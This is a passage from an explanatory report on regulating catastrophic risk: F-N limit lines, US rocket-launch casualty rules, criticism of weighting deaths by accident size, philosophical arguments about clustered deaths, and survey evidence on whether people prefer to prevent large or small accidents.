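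Neither line limits the harm from a whole industry, because each applies to one plant at a time. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly on the British line, and no accident killed more than 1,000 people, they would cause an average of about 105 deaths a year. An accident that killed at least 50 people would happen about every three and a half years. Most real sites are well below the line, but a regulator who only compared each site with the line wouldn't notice the total expected harm rising as companies built more sites.

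Shipping regulators have tried to link permitted harm to the value of the activity. They took aviation's ratio of deaths to company revenue, a proxy for benefits, and used it as a target for ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as advances in basic science. Such a ratio also lets total deaths grow with an industry's revenue.

### Rocket launches

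American rules for commercial rocket launches limit both expected harm and high-consequence events. The current text, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, limits expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public to 100 in a million per launch, the figure mentioned earlier. This limit doesn't count people in aircraft. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

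A rocket that meets both limits may still need more protection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes high-consequence events as incidents that could involve several casualties, massive toxic exposure, extensive damage to property or the environment, or harm to national security. To guard against them, an operator must use a system that aborts the flight if the rocket goes off course, prove the rocket's reliability to the FAA's satisfaction, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties. Conditional expected casualties are the average number of casualties, assuming the failure has already happened.

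Suppose a rocket has a 1 in a million chance of failing over a city, and such a failure would kill or injure ten people on average. Its expected casualties are 0.00001, a tenth of the limit for the launch. But its conditional expected casualties, the average if the failure happens, are ten. That is 10,000 times the threshold, so the operator would need an abort system or a very convincing record of reliability. A rocket that fails over empty ocean in one launch out of 20, with 0.0005 expected casualties per failure, meets both limits without an abort system or such a record.

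The FAA is considering changes to the second kind of limit. In November 2026 it proposed three amendments, which are open for comment until December 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One concerns spacecraft that fall from orbit without any control over where they land. Operators currently have to do the conditional calculation for these spacecraft because they can't abort the fall and, the FAA says, none of the vehicles comes close to the required reliability. Under the proposal, an operator could skip the calculation by showing that the spacecraft would break into pieces too small to make an accident with several casualties likely. The FAA reasons that the debris would spread over very large areas, where separate fragments are unlikely to injure several people if the operator meets the launch rules' overall limit on expected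 casualties. A broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026).

All these limits apply per launch, so the harm they permit in a year depends on the number of launches. Elon Musk has talked about as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. If each carried the maximum permitted risk, they would cause an average of one casualty a year among the public on the ground.

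The FAA closes the most dangerous airspace around a space launch. Until June 2026, it also let no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months fly through the outer parts of the hazard areas. According to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026), this cap gave the agency 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. These figures fit a risk of about 1 in 10 million for each aircraft. The FAA then removed the cap but kept the closures. Ten times as many flights through these areas would raise the chance of a fatal accident within 80 years from 5% to about 40%, even if each flight were no more dangerous than before.

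### The Evans-Verlander objection

The best-known criticism of F-N limit lines is that they lead to inconsistent judgments. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk* that the lines can also lead to unreasonable conclusions, and that regulators should judge average harm instead.

Evans and Verlander argue that FN-criterion lines are inconsistent. They assume that two systems that are each tolerable should be tolerable together, and that two that are each intolerable should be intolerable together. If each system is exactly at its limit, the pair should therefore be exactly at its limit too. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, sets out their counterexample using the line F = 1/N, which is far more lenient than any real criterion but makes the arithmetic easy.

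System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both are exactly at the limit, because the line permits 1/10 = 0.1 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 1/100 = 0.01 a year with 100 or more.

Now a regulator assesses the two as one system. Accidents with at least 10 deaths happen 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, since a 100-death accident also kills at least 10. The permitted frequency is still 0.1, so the combined system scores 0.11/0.1 = 1.1 and fails. The regulator could instead double the allowance because there are two systems, using the line 2/N. Accidents with at least 10 deaths may then happen 0.2 times a year, and the system scores 0.11/0.2 = 0.55. The combined system is therefore slightly over the limit on the first line and well under it on the second.

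The two systems touch the line at different places, so the pair's score isn't the sum of their separate scores. Expected deaths do sum, so the pair has two a year when each system has one. If each system exactly meets a limit of one, the pair exactly meets a combined limit of two.

Under any rule, the regulator still has to decide whether the combined system gets one allowance or two. Under the single line, a company could turn a failing plant into two passing ones by dividing it on paper. HSE partly guards against this by applying its criterion to a whole "major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. An operator therefore can't assess each tank separately, but it could still divide the activity by selling half the site.

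The charge of unreasonableness is that a plant passes or fails only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because using it to choose between systems means picking the one whose worst point is least bad. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares two plants that are both exactly at the limit under the British line, F = 0.01/N. The first can have only one kind of accident and has 0.01 expected deaths a year. The second touches the line at every whole number of deaths and has 0.075. The rule treats them as equally tolerable, although the second causes 7.5 times as many deaths on average.

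The line can even rule out a plant with fewer expected deaths than one it allows. Suppose the only possible accident at a plant kills 100 people and has a yearly probability of 0.00011. The plant fails because the line permits 0.0001, yet the plant's expected deaths are 0.011 a year. Høj's second plant passes with nearly seven times as many. A risk-neutral regulator would choose the plant that failed, even though TU Delft describes a line with slope -1 as "risk neutral".

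A defender of the line could answer that it is meant to restrain large accidents, and that expected deaths are a separate matter. This is a fair answer to the last example only if the regulator limits expected deaths separately, and it doesn't address the inconsistency.

### Expected disutility and the Dutch alternative

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility instead, as in the earlier scores for systems A to D. The regulator weights each accident's death toll, for example by squaring it, and multiplies the result by the accident's frequency. System 1 then scores 0.1 × 10² = 10, System 2 scores 0.01 × 100² = 100 and the pair scores 110. The combined score is always the sum of the separate scores, so the inconsistency disappears, and every accident counts towards the total.

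For a plant with only one possible accident, the limit line and the disutility formula are equivalent. The condition F ≤ C/N² is the same as F × N² ≤ C, so the steepness of the line corresponds to the power in the formula. Høj uses this to convert the slopes into money. If one death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, then at a slope of -2 an accident with 100 deaths counts as a loss of 70 billion francs, a hundred times the value of 100 separate deaths. An accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 trillion francs. At a slope of -3, it counts as 7,000 trillion, far more than the world's yearly output.

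Høj concludes that regulators should estimate the indirect damage from a large accident and include it in the calculation, rather than represent it with a slope. That is good advice where the reason for the slope is economic disruption or lost trust, which an analyst can try to estimate. It would not satisfy someone who thinks deaths are worse simply because they happen together. But that person should still be willing to say how many separate deaths are as bad as one accident that kills 1,000. A slope of -2 implies a million.

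A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another rule, which takes the yearly number of deaths across the country and adds a penalty for its variability. The expected number plus three times the standard deviation must not exceed 100β, where β is larger for voluntary and beneficial activities. The standard deviation measures how far a year's deaths typically differ from the average. TU Delft illustrates it with two systems that both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. One has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1.0, so they score 0.31 and 3.01. (The textbook gives 0.1 for both, because its variance formula doesn't square the number of deaths.)

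This rule also explains how a slope of -2 can follow from a national budget. Suppose there are 1,000 independent sites, each with a small probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is about n × √(1,000p). For large accidents the average is small by comparison, so the rule reduces to 3n × √(1,000p) ≤ 100β. With β = 0.03 the right-hand side is 3, and rearranging gives p ≤ 0.001/n², which is the Dutch line. With 4,000 sites, the permitted frequency at each would be a quarter of that. The national rule therefore tightens the limit on each site as the number of sites grows, while a fixed line for each site does not.

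However, the rule gives odd results when accidents are likely. A system that is certain to kill 100 people every year scores 100, because its total never varies. A system that has a 50% chance of killing 100 people each year, and otherwise kills nobody, scores 50 + 3 × 50 = 200. The second system gets the worse score even though it kills half as many people on average. This hardly matters for floods and chemical explosions, which are rare, but it makes the rule unsuitable for technologies that have many accidents a year from a shared cause.

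### F-N lines as a screening tool

British officials knew of these criticisms and kept using F-N curves. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that the method had drawbacks but called it "a helpful tool if used sensibly". O'Donnell lists Evans and Verlander's concern in a comparison of risk measures, notes that a 1998 article by Hirst had addressed it, and concludes that F-N curves have no significant disadvantages.

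Part of the case for them is that a single total hides information. The imaginary chemical plant has 0.0105 expected deaths a year, but an inspector couldn't tell from that number alone whether to worry about fires or the toxic cloud. The inspector can see from the plant's curve that fires account for 38% of the expected deaths and the cloud for 19%, which helps in choosing between sprinklers and a smaller chemical store. This is a reason to draw the curve, but Evans and Verlander's objection is to using a line across it as the test of what is tolerable.

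O'Donnell proposes using the line only for an initial judgement about new building near a plant. HSE would divide the graph into four bands with three parallel lines of slope -1 and see where the plant's curve falls. If the curve were well above the top line, HSE would firmly advise against development. Planners would also have maps of expected deaths, and could weigh jobs and other local benefits before deciding.

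The inconsistency matters little there, because a combined site that scores 1.1 instead of 1.0 gets a closer look, which can take its expected deaths into account. If the same threshold decided whether a plant could have a licence, the regulator would refuse that site but would have to approve it if two companies each applied for half.

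## Is one large loss morally worse than many small ones with the same death toll?

An accident that kills 1,000 people can be worse than 1,000 separate deaths because of its effects on the survivors. It is much harder to show that the deaths are worse simply because they happen together. If clustering were bad in itself, a regulator could penalise large accidents by a fixed formula, as the Dutch limit line does, but if it is bad only because of its effects, the regulator has to find out what they are.

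### Weighting an accident by a power of its death toll

Analysts who raise an accident's death toll to a power disagree about which power to use. Wilson suggested 2, Ferreira and Slesin suggested 3, and Griesmeyer and Okrent suggested 1.2. The table shows how much more deaths count when they happen in one accident than when they happen separately.

| Power | Accident with 100 deaths | Accident with 10,000 deaths |
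|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 times as much | 6.3 times as much |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

If the badness of an accident is its death toll raised to the power of 3, an accident with 10,000 deaths is as bad as a trillion separate deaths, more than a hundred times the world's population.

The weights also apply to improbable accidents. Suppose a dam has a 1 in a million chance each year of bursting and killing 10,000 people, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. At a power of 1.2, removing this risk is worth as much as preventing 0.06 separate deaths a year. The figure rises to 100 deaths a year at a power of 2 and to a million at a power of 3.

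Nuclear engineers began to argue in the 1970s that society is averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich trace the argument to accident statistics, which show that large accidents are much rarer than small ones. The engineers took this pattern to reflect social attitudes. If accidents with ten times the deaths happen a hundred times less often, for example, their reasoning suggests weighting each accident by the square of its death toll.

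But we can't infer how much people care from accident statistics. Car crashes rarely kill more than five people because few cars carry more than five. Large fires may be rare because they need several failures at once, or because sprinklers prevent them cheaply. A society that valued every death equally would still buy sprinklers. Even if the statistics did reflect an attitude, it could be mistaken, and most surveys find the opposite preference.

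### Counting every death equally

Someone who dies in a plane crash doesn't lose more because 200 other passengers die too. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that respect for people as separate individuals means considering each person's loss by itself. On this view, deaths in large accidents should count neither more nor less than other deaths, though the philosopher Victor Tadros has defended counting them less.

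Tadros compares two options. Under the first, exactly one person dies. Under the second, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person does and a 25% chance that two do. Both have one expected death. Tadros prefers the second for two reasons. He thinks there is a special reason to avoid harm that is certain to occur, and that when two people die, no single person suffers both losses. Steuwer replies that, on this view, we have less reason to prevent the second death than the first, although the second is just as bad for the person who dies.

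Another argument for equal weights is that any other weighting will sometimes lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a safety agency can afford only one of two programmes. One prevents 500 separate deaths a year. The other removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000, which is one expected death. An agency that squares death tolls gives the first programme a score of 500 and the second a score of 1,000. It chooses the second, and an average of 499 more people die each year. Raising death tolls to a power below 1 leads to similar mistakes. An agency that used square roots would prevent ten separate deaths, which score 10, rather than one accident that was certain to kill 64, which scores 8.

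The appeal to averages is less persuasive for very rare events. System C, which has a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 10 million people, will almost certainly kill nobody in any period we could observe. A planner can reasonably doubt whether an average that takes millions of years to emerge should guide a decision now. But that doubt doesn't show that the planner should give C more weight, because it could equally be a reason to ignore C, which will most likely kill nobody.

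### Keeney's theorem

Clustered deaths can result from sharing risk fairly, which gave Ralph Keeney a reason to accept them. His paper *Equity and Public Risk* starts from a preference for balancing the risks that different people face, other things being equal. Suppose Ann's job is certain to kill her and Bob is safe, so exactly one person will die. If they share the danger so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying, this is fairer, but there is now a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Tadros's second option has the same probabilities.

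A planner who judges outcomes solely by the number of deaths can prefer the shared danger only if two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. If h(1) and h(2) are the badness of one and two deaths, sharing is better when ½h(1) + ¼h(2) is less than h(1), which simplifies to h(2) < 2h(1). Keeney proved more generally that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks must also favour the more spread-out distribution of death tolls, so it can't be catastrophe averse.

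The conflict also arises in larger groups. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compares the certain death of one unidentified person among N people with an independent 1/N risk to each of them. If N is 100, the independent risks carry about a 26% chance of two or more deaths, which cannot happen in the first case.

But Ann and Bob could toss a coin to decide who does the dangerous job. Each would then have a 50% risk of dying, and exactly one of them would die. Keeney's proof excludes this solution because it assumes that people's risks are independent, whereas the coin toss makes one person safe whenever the other dies.

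*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. In its main example, one person starts with a 50% risk and the other with a 25% risk. Transferring risk from the first person to the second leaves each with a 37.5% risk. The table shows several ways these equal risks could be related.

| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
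|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Equal risks, slightly negatively correlated | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, never die together | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Equal risks, always die together | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Every row has 0.75 expected deaths. Equalising the two people's risks makes it more likely that both die, as long as their risks are at least as correlated afterwards as before. If the correlation falls far enough, the fairer arrangement makes it less likely that both die.

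With more than two people, correlations between pairs don't show how likely everyone is to die. Bernard and colleagues describe a case in which no two of three people's risks are correlated, either before or after a transfer of risk. The transfer increases the variance of the death toll, but the chance that all three die falls from 1 in 8 to zero.

New technology can make people's risks both more equal and more correlated. A better navigation system for cars might reduce the difference in risk between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. The paper mentions this possibility only in passing, but the possibility shows why the independence assumption matters. The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe is sharper here than in Keeney's original theorem.

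Lichtenstein and colleagues, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, concluded in 1990 that a planner can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophe. The coin toss is a counterexample because it equalises risk without adding expected deaths or making a double death possible. Where the goals do conflict, the theorem doesn't determine which should give way. A regulator who cares about fairness can also limit each person's risk directly, as HSE does, without treating large accidents more leniently.

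### Diamond's example

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a coin toss to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the best policy maximises the sum of people's wellbeing. He thought it fairer to toss a coin for a prize than to give it to one person outright, although a utilitarian is indifferent between the two. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, similarly distinguished fairness in the risks people face beforehand (ex ante) from fairness in the deaths that occur (ex post).

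Rheinberger and Treich use a life-and-death version of Diamond's example with three situations. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die. In the second, the toss decides which one of them dies. In the third, Bob dies whatever the result. The expected number of deaths is one in each situation.

The table applies five welfare functions, which are formulas that score a situation based on the wellbeing of everyone in it. Being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

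| Welfare function | Shared fate | Coin picks the victim | Bob always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive, with ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian function adds up each person's expected wellbeing. Prioritarian functions give more weight to people who are worse off, here by taking square roots. The ex ante version takes the square root of each person's expected wellbeing, so it ranks two people with a 50% chance of survival above one who is certain to live and one who is certain to die. But it ranks a coin flip that decides whether both people live or both die the same as one that decides which one dies, because each person's chance of survival is 50% in both cases.

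The ex post version instead takes the square root of each person's actual wellbeing in each outcome. This makes no difference when wellbeing is 1 for everyone alive and 0 for everyone dead, since the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0.

The equally distributed equivalent is the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With square roots, one person at 1 and another at 0 are as good as two people at 0.25. The function therefore ranks the shared fate higher, because neither person does worse than the other. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) defends functions of this type because they take account of inequality but follow people's own expected wellbeing when everyone shares the same fate.

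The last function, which Bommier and Zuber proposed, can go either way. For each outcome it calculates

(1/ε) × (1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's wellbeing, and then averages the results using the probabilities of the outcomes. If ε is 0.5, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth only 1.5. The shared fate scores half of 1.5, or 0.75, which makes the function catastrophe averse. If ε is −0.5, two survivors are worth 2.5 and the shared fate scores 1.25, so the function prefers clustering.

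The mathematics doesn't determine the sign of ε. A planner has to decide whether clustering is bad before choosing the sign, so the formula expresses catastrophe aversion without justifying it. The two functions that are sensitive to clustering also assign the same value to a fair coin toss and to Bob's certain death. The usual choice in practice is neutral. Rheinberger and Treich point out that popular economic models of climate change use a utilitarian function, so they give no extra weight to catastrophe.

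### The cost of giving up separability

A welfare function is separable if a planner can ignore people whom a decision doesn't affect. Functions that are sensitive to clustering lack this property because, under them, the badness of one death depends on how many other people die.

Weighting deaths by the size of the accident has strange consequences for a rescuer. Suppose one person is trapped after an accident that has already killed 100 people, another is trapped alone elsewhere, and the rescuer can reach only one of them. If the rescuer squares death tolls, the 101st death in the large accident adds 101² − 100² = 201 to the total, while the other death adds 1. Saving the first person is therefore 201 times as important, only because 100 other people are already dead. If the rescuer takes square roots instead, the 101st death adds only about 0.05, so the rescuer should save the person who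 is alone. The two lives are equally important only if every death has the same weight.

Fleurbaey found the same problem in the functions he defends. Suppose Ann can have a wellbeing of 2 for certain or take an even gamble between 4 and 0, while Bob has 2 whatever she chooses. Ann's expected wellbeing is 2 either way. But with the square-root version of the equally distributed equivalent, the score falls from 2 to about 1.71 if she gambles, because she will end up either better or worse off than Bob.

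The dead are the clearest case of people whom a decision can't affect. Under a non-separable function, the wellbeing of past generations may change which risks people should take today. A planner could leave the dead out, but then the right answer would depend on when the planner made the calculation, since people counted at first would be left out once they died. Fleurbaey considers this a deep failure of rationality.

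Fleurbaey also proved that two modest conditions are enough to rule out any sensitivity to clustering. One is that an option can't be worse overall if it is better in every possible outcome. The other is that when the members of a group share exactly the same fate and everyone else faces no risk, the planner should favour a choice that raises the expected wellbeing of everyone in the group. Any rule that satisfies both conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected wellbeing, and clustering doesn't affect that sum.

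A catastrophe-averse planner would presumably reject the second condition. The planner would then sometimes stop 1,000 volunteers from taking a risk that is worthwhile for each of them, because they might all die together, even if their deaths would affect nobody else. This is a serious objection to catastrophe aversion, since its main support is intuition about cases in which other people are usually affected.

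### Contractualism about risk

All the welfare functions combine gains and losses across people, which some philosophers reject. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. One natural way to apply this is to compare the strongest individual complaints rather than add up everyone's complaints. Scanlon imagines Jones, a worker suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Saving Jones would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers, but Scanlon thinks no number of annoyed viewers should outweigh Jones's pain.

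Risk makes it unclear which complaints to compare. Ex ante contractualists consider the chance of harm that each person faces beforehand. Ex post contractualists consider the complaints of those who will be harmed, even if nobody yet knows who they are.

Steuwer tests both views with a comet that carries a deadly pathogen, building on cases by Michael Otsuka. The government can stop the comet in one of two ways. Either a man in Florida loses his leg, or 40 million Californians are put at risk. The Californian risk could take three forms. A giant roulette wheel could kill exactly one random person. Guns pointed at every Californian could each have an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing. Or a gas could have a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone in the state. All three have one expected death and give each Californian a 1 in 40 million risk of dying.

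An ex ante contractualist compares the certain loss of a leg with a 1 in 40 million chance of death. The person who would lose the leg has the stronger complaint, so the government may put California at risk in all three cases, regardless of how clustered the deaths would be.

More surprisingly, ex post contractualism implies that a 1 in 40 million risk of killing everyone in California is easier to justify than the certain death of one person. The wheel is certain to kill someone, and that person's complaint about dying outweighs the lost leg. With the guns, there is a 63% chance that anyone dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. With the gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, because either all 40 million people die or nobody does. The complaint against the gas is tiny, so the government may release it.

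The ex post contractualist could avoid this by adding up the Californians' small complaints, but that seems to allow adding up the football fans' complaints too. One could reply that even a tiny risk of death differs in kind from annoyance. Steuwer answers that an ex ante contractualist could make the same distinction and add up the small risks, so the distinction is no reason to prefer the ex post view.

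Steuwer accepts a version of the ex ante view. If one Californian had a genetic condition that made a release of dust certain to kill them, that person would have a full complaint against death, even if nobody could identify them. But in the roulette case it isn't determined beforehand who will die, so each person has only a small complaint.

Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues against the ex ante view because it has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) also argue against relying on each person's prospects. They discuss choices, including a 2009 decision about mammograms, where the option with the higher expected value for everyone leads to a much worse outcome for whoever ends up worst off. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur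 and the risks people have to live under.

None of this supports an extra weight for clustered deaths. Clustering makes no difference on the ex ante view, and it is better on the ex post view unless complaints are added together. A planner who minimised expected deaths would choose the lost leg in all three cases. Only a rule such as squaring death tolls makes the gas the worst, with a score of 40 million compared with 1 for the wheel and 2 for the guns. Many people would probably agree that the gas is the worst, but the loss of an entire state would also harm millions of people elsewhere, which the scores don't include.

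### Clustering that is bad for its effects

Schelling's example of a family of four shows how much the effects of a death on survivors can matter. The family must choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each member has a 1 in 4 chance of dying, whether they fly together or separately. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 4 chance that they all die, leaving no one in the family to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Schelling argues for flying together because it avoids bereavement within the family, which is a separate harm from death.

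Rheinberger and Treich find it reasonable for the US president to fly separately from the vice-president but together with family. A rule based on the number of deaths can't explain both choices, because a crash would kill two people whether the president was flying with the vice-president or with a spouse. The country needs one of its two leaders to survive, while a spouse who flies separately may be left without a partner.

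The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems. One has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would do far more than a million times the social harm of losing 200. That is plausible because such a loss would wreck the country for the survivors, but it doesn't follow that an accident with 400 deaths is more than twice as bad as one with 200.

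*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three other grounds for precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate an expected loss. Someone who counts every death equally can accept all three, because the first two are reasons to correct mistakes in weighing expected harm and the third concerns what to do when expected harm is unknown.

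Fleurbaey suspects that avoiding catastrophe seems attractive in itself only because people worry that losing one generation would endanger the next. If so, those future people are additional victims, and a planner should count them directly.

One way to test whether a single large loss is worse apart from its wider effects is to imagine 1,000 hermits on separate islands who have no relatives, don't know of one another and do no work that anyone depends on. In one case, a single storm kills them all. In the other, 1,000 small storms kill them over ten years. If each hermit dies at the same age in both cases, it is hard to say what would make the single storm worse.

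Someone who still thinks one large loss is worse needs to explain which connection between the deaths matters. Deaths can share a time, a place, a cause or a community. Sharing a time is surely not enough, since more than 150,000 people die on an ordinary day. A shared cause may help identify who is to blame, but 1,000 acts of negligence that each kill one person are hardly better than one that kills 1,000. A shared community seems more important, probably because of what the survivors lose.

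A planner can also include people's horror at a large disaster as an effect. Richard Posner did so in a rough estimate of the cost of human extinction, using an inflated value of $28 million for each life. That is about 3.5 times the figure of about $8 million that, according to Rheinberger and Treich, the US Environmental Protection Agency used for ordinary risks. Squaring the death toll would instead multiply the value of each life by 12 billion, the future population that Posner assumed.

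A power of N can't represent these effects well, because they depend on who dies and how much others relied on them. Suppose one plane crash kills 300 tourists from 30 countries and another kills 300 of a small country's 400 doctors. At a power of 2, both score 90,000. A third crash that kills the only 20 engineers able to run that country's power grid scores 400, even if the resulting blackout kills more people than either of the other crashes.

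## Which do people choose to prevent, large accidents or small ones?

In most surveys where people must choose between preventing large accidents and preventing small ones, more of them choose to prevent the small ones. Yet regulators often justify stricter limits on large accidents by saying that the public fears them more. In 1975, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones, according to Rheinberger and Treich. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, noted that many agencies still gave large accidents extra weight without evidence that the public wanted this.

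### Surveys of the public

In an experiment published in 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that each kill one person or of accidents that each kill 300. Rheinberger and Treich report that over 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents.

British railways provide a more practical test because the industry used survey results to decide how much to spend on safety. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £715,330 where passengers had substantial control over the risk, and at £2 million where a risk affected many people who had little control. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain that the higher figure came from the judgement of experienced decision-makers, who had considered the potential for catastrophe along with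 dread, blame and other factors.

London Underground began a safety research programme after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. As part of this programme, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 passengers whether 25–30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than 25–30 deaths in separate ones (*Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, 1995). 20% agreed and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but anyone who thought the two were equally bad would also have disagreed.

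Respondents in the study also compared two safety schemes that would each prevent 25–30 deaths over 25 years, one in large accidents and the other in small ones. Forty-six percent preferred the small-accident scheme, 23% preferred the large-accident scheme, and 31% thought they were equally good.

The researchers also asked how many deaths each scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. They first calculated that people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident, but later revised this to 0.79 because simple averages of ratios can mislead. Suppose half of a group values preventing a large-accident death twice as much as preventing a small-accident death, and the other half values it half as much. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which makes the group seem to favor preventing large-accident deaths, although the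 two halves cancel out. The revised method gives 1.

Later rail surveys had similar results. In 1998 only 20% of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety before road safety. A crash at Ladbroke Grove in London then killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage, but the share was only 23% in a follow-up survey. In 2003 the rail industry dropped its higher value for large accidents, partly because of these results.

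*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two surveys from 2006, of almost 3,000 people in total, that compared different kinds of rail death. Respondents did not value preventing a death in a multiple-death accident significantly more than preventing a single death. The estimated ratio of the two values was 1.18 for a large collision caused by a signal failure. Whether victims were to blame mattered far more to respondents than how many others died with them. They valued preventing the death of a drunk adult who fell off a platform only a third as much as preventing that of a passenger who behaved responsibly.

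In Rheinberger's choice experiment on road accidents, people chose as if they raised each accident's death toll to a power, estimated at 0.84, so six deaths in one accident counted as about 4.5 separate deaths. At the same power, 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 330, but the experiment covered only one to six deaths a year. In tasks with up to 100 deaths, neither lay people nor hazard experts were averse to large accidents.

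Officials' preferences may differ from the public's. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, asked Swedes to choose between hypothetical public safety projects. Members of the public most often preferred to prevent many small accidents rather than one large one. Public administrators were evenly divided, with about 40% on each side and 20% who had no preference.

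### Studies that found aversion to large accidents

Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991), in *Elicitation of Decision-Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, found strong catastrophe aversion among French officials. They asked the officials what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of one with ten deaths. Someone who counted every death equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and a catastrophe-averse person would give lower probabilities. The study included only 23 officials (22 in Rheinberger and Treich's account), but they were most of the people who made decisions about major hazards around Lyon. Because they were responsible for local safety, their answers may reflect the constraints of their jobs as well as their views about deaths.

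A much larger Japanese study, *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay* (Itaoka, Saito and colleagues, 2006), seems at first to show extreme aversion to disasters. It analysed answers from 639 of the 910 people surveyed. Respondents chose between programmes that would raise their taxes and reduce deaths from a nuclear disaster, routine fossil-fuel pollution or both. They were willing to pay about 60 times as much to prevent each expected death from the nuclear disaster as to prevent one from pollution.

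Some respondents first considered two unnamed activities, with different figures that made expected deaths from disasters equal to routine deaths. The factor of 60 then disappeared.

| | Power generation, estimated risks | Unnamed activities, hypothetical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 30 in a million | 50 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected disaster deaths a year | 0.12 | 100 |
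| Routine deaths a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Value per expected disaster death prevented | over 30,000 yen | 291 yen |
| Value per routine death prevented | about 500 yen | 433 yen |

The likely explanation is that respondents considered how many people a disaster would kill but ignored its probability. Suppose a household would pay 1,800 yen for a programme that cuts the death toll of a nuclear disaster from 4,000 to 2,000. Because the disaster is unlikely, the programme prevents only 0.06 expected deaths a year, which works out to 30,000 yen per death prevented. But the household may have been offering 1,800 yen to save 2,000 lives, without considering how unlikely the disaster was.

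A simpler question in the same survey gives better evidence of aversion to large accidents. When asked whether they would rather prevent deaths from disasters or the same number of routine deaths, half of respondents had no preference, but two-thirds of the rest chose to prevent the disaster deaths.

### Rheinberger and Treich's review

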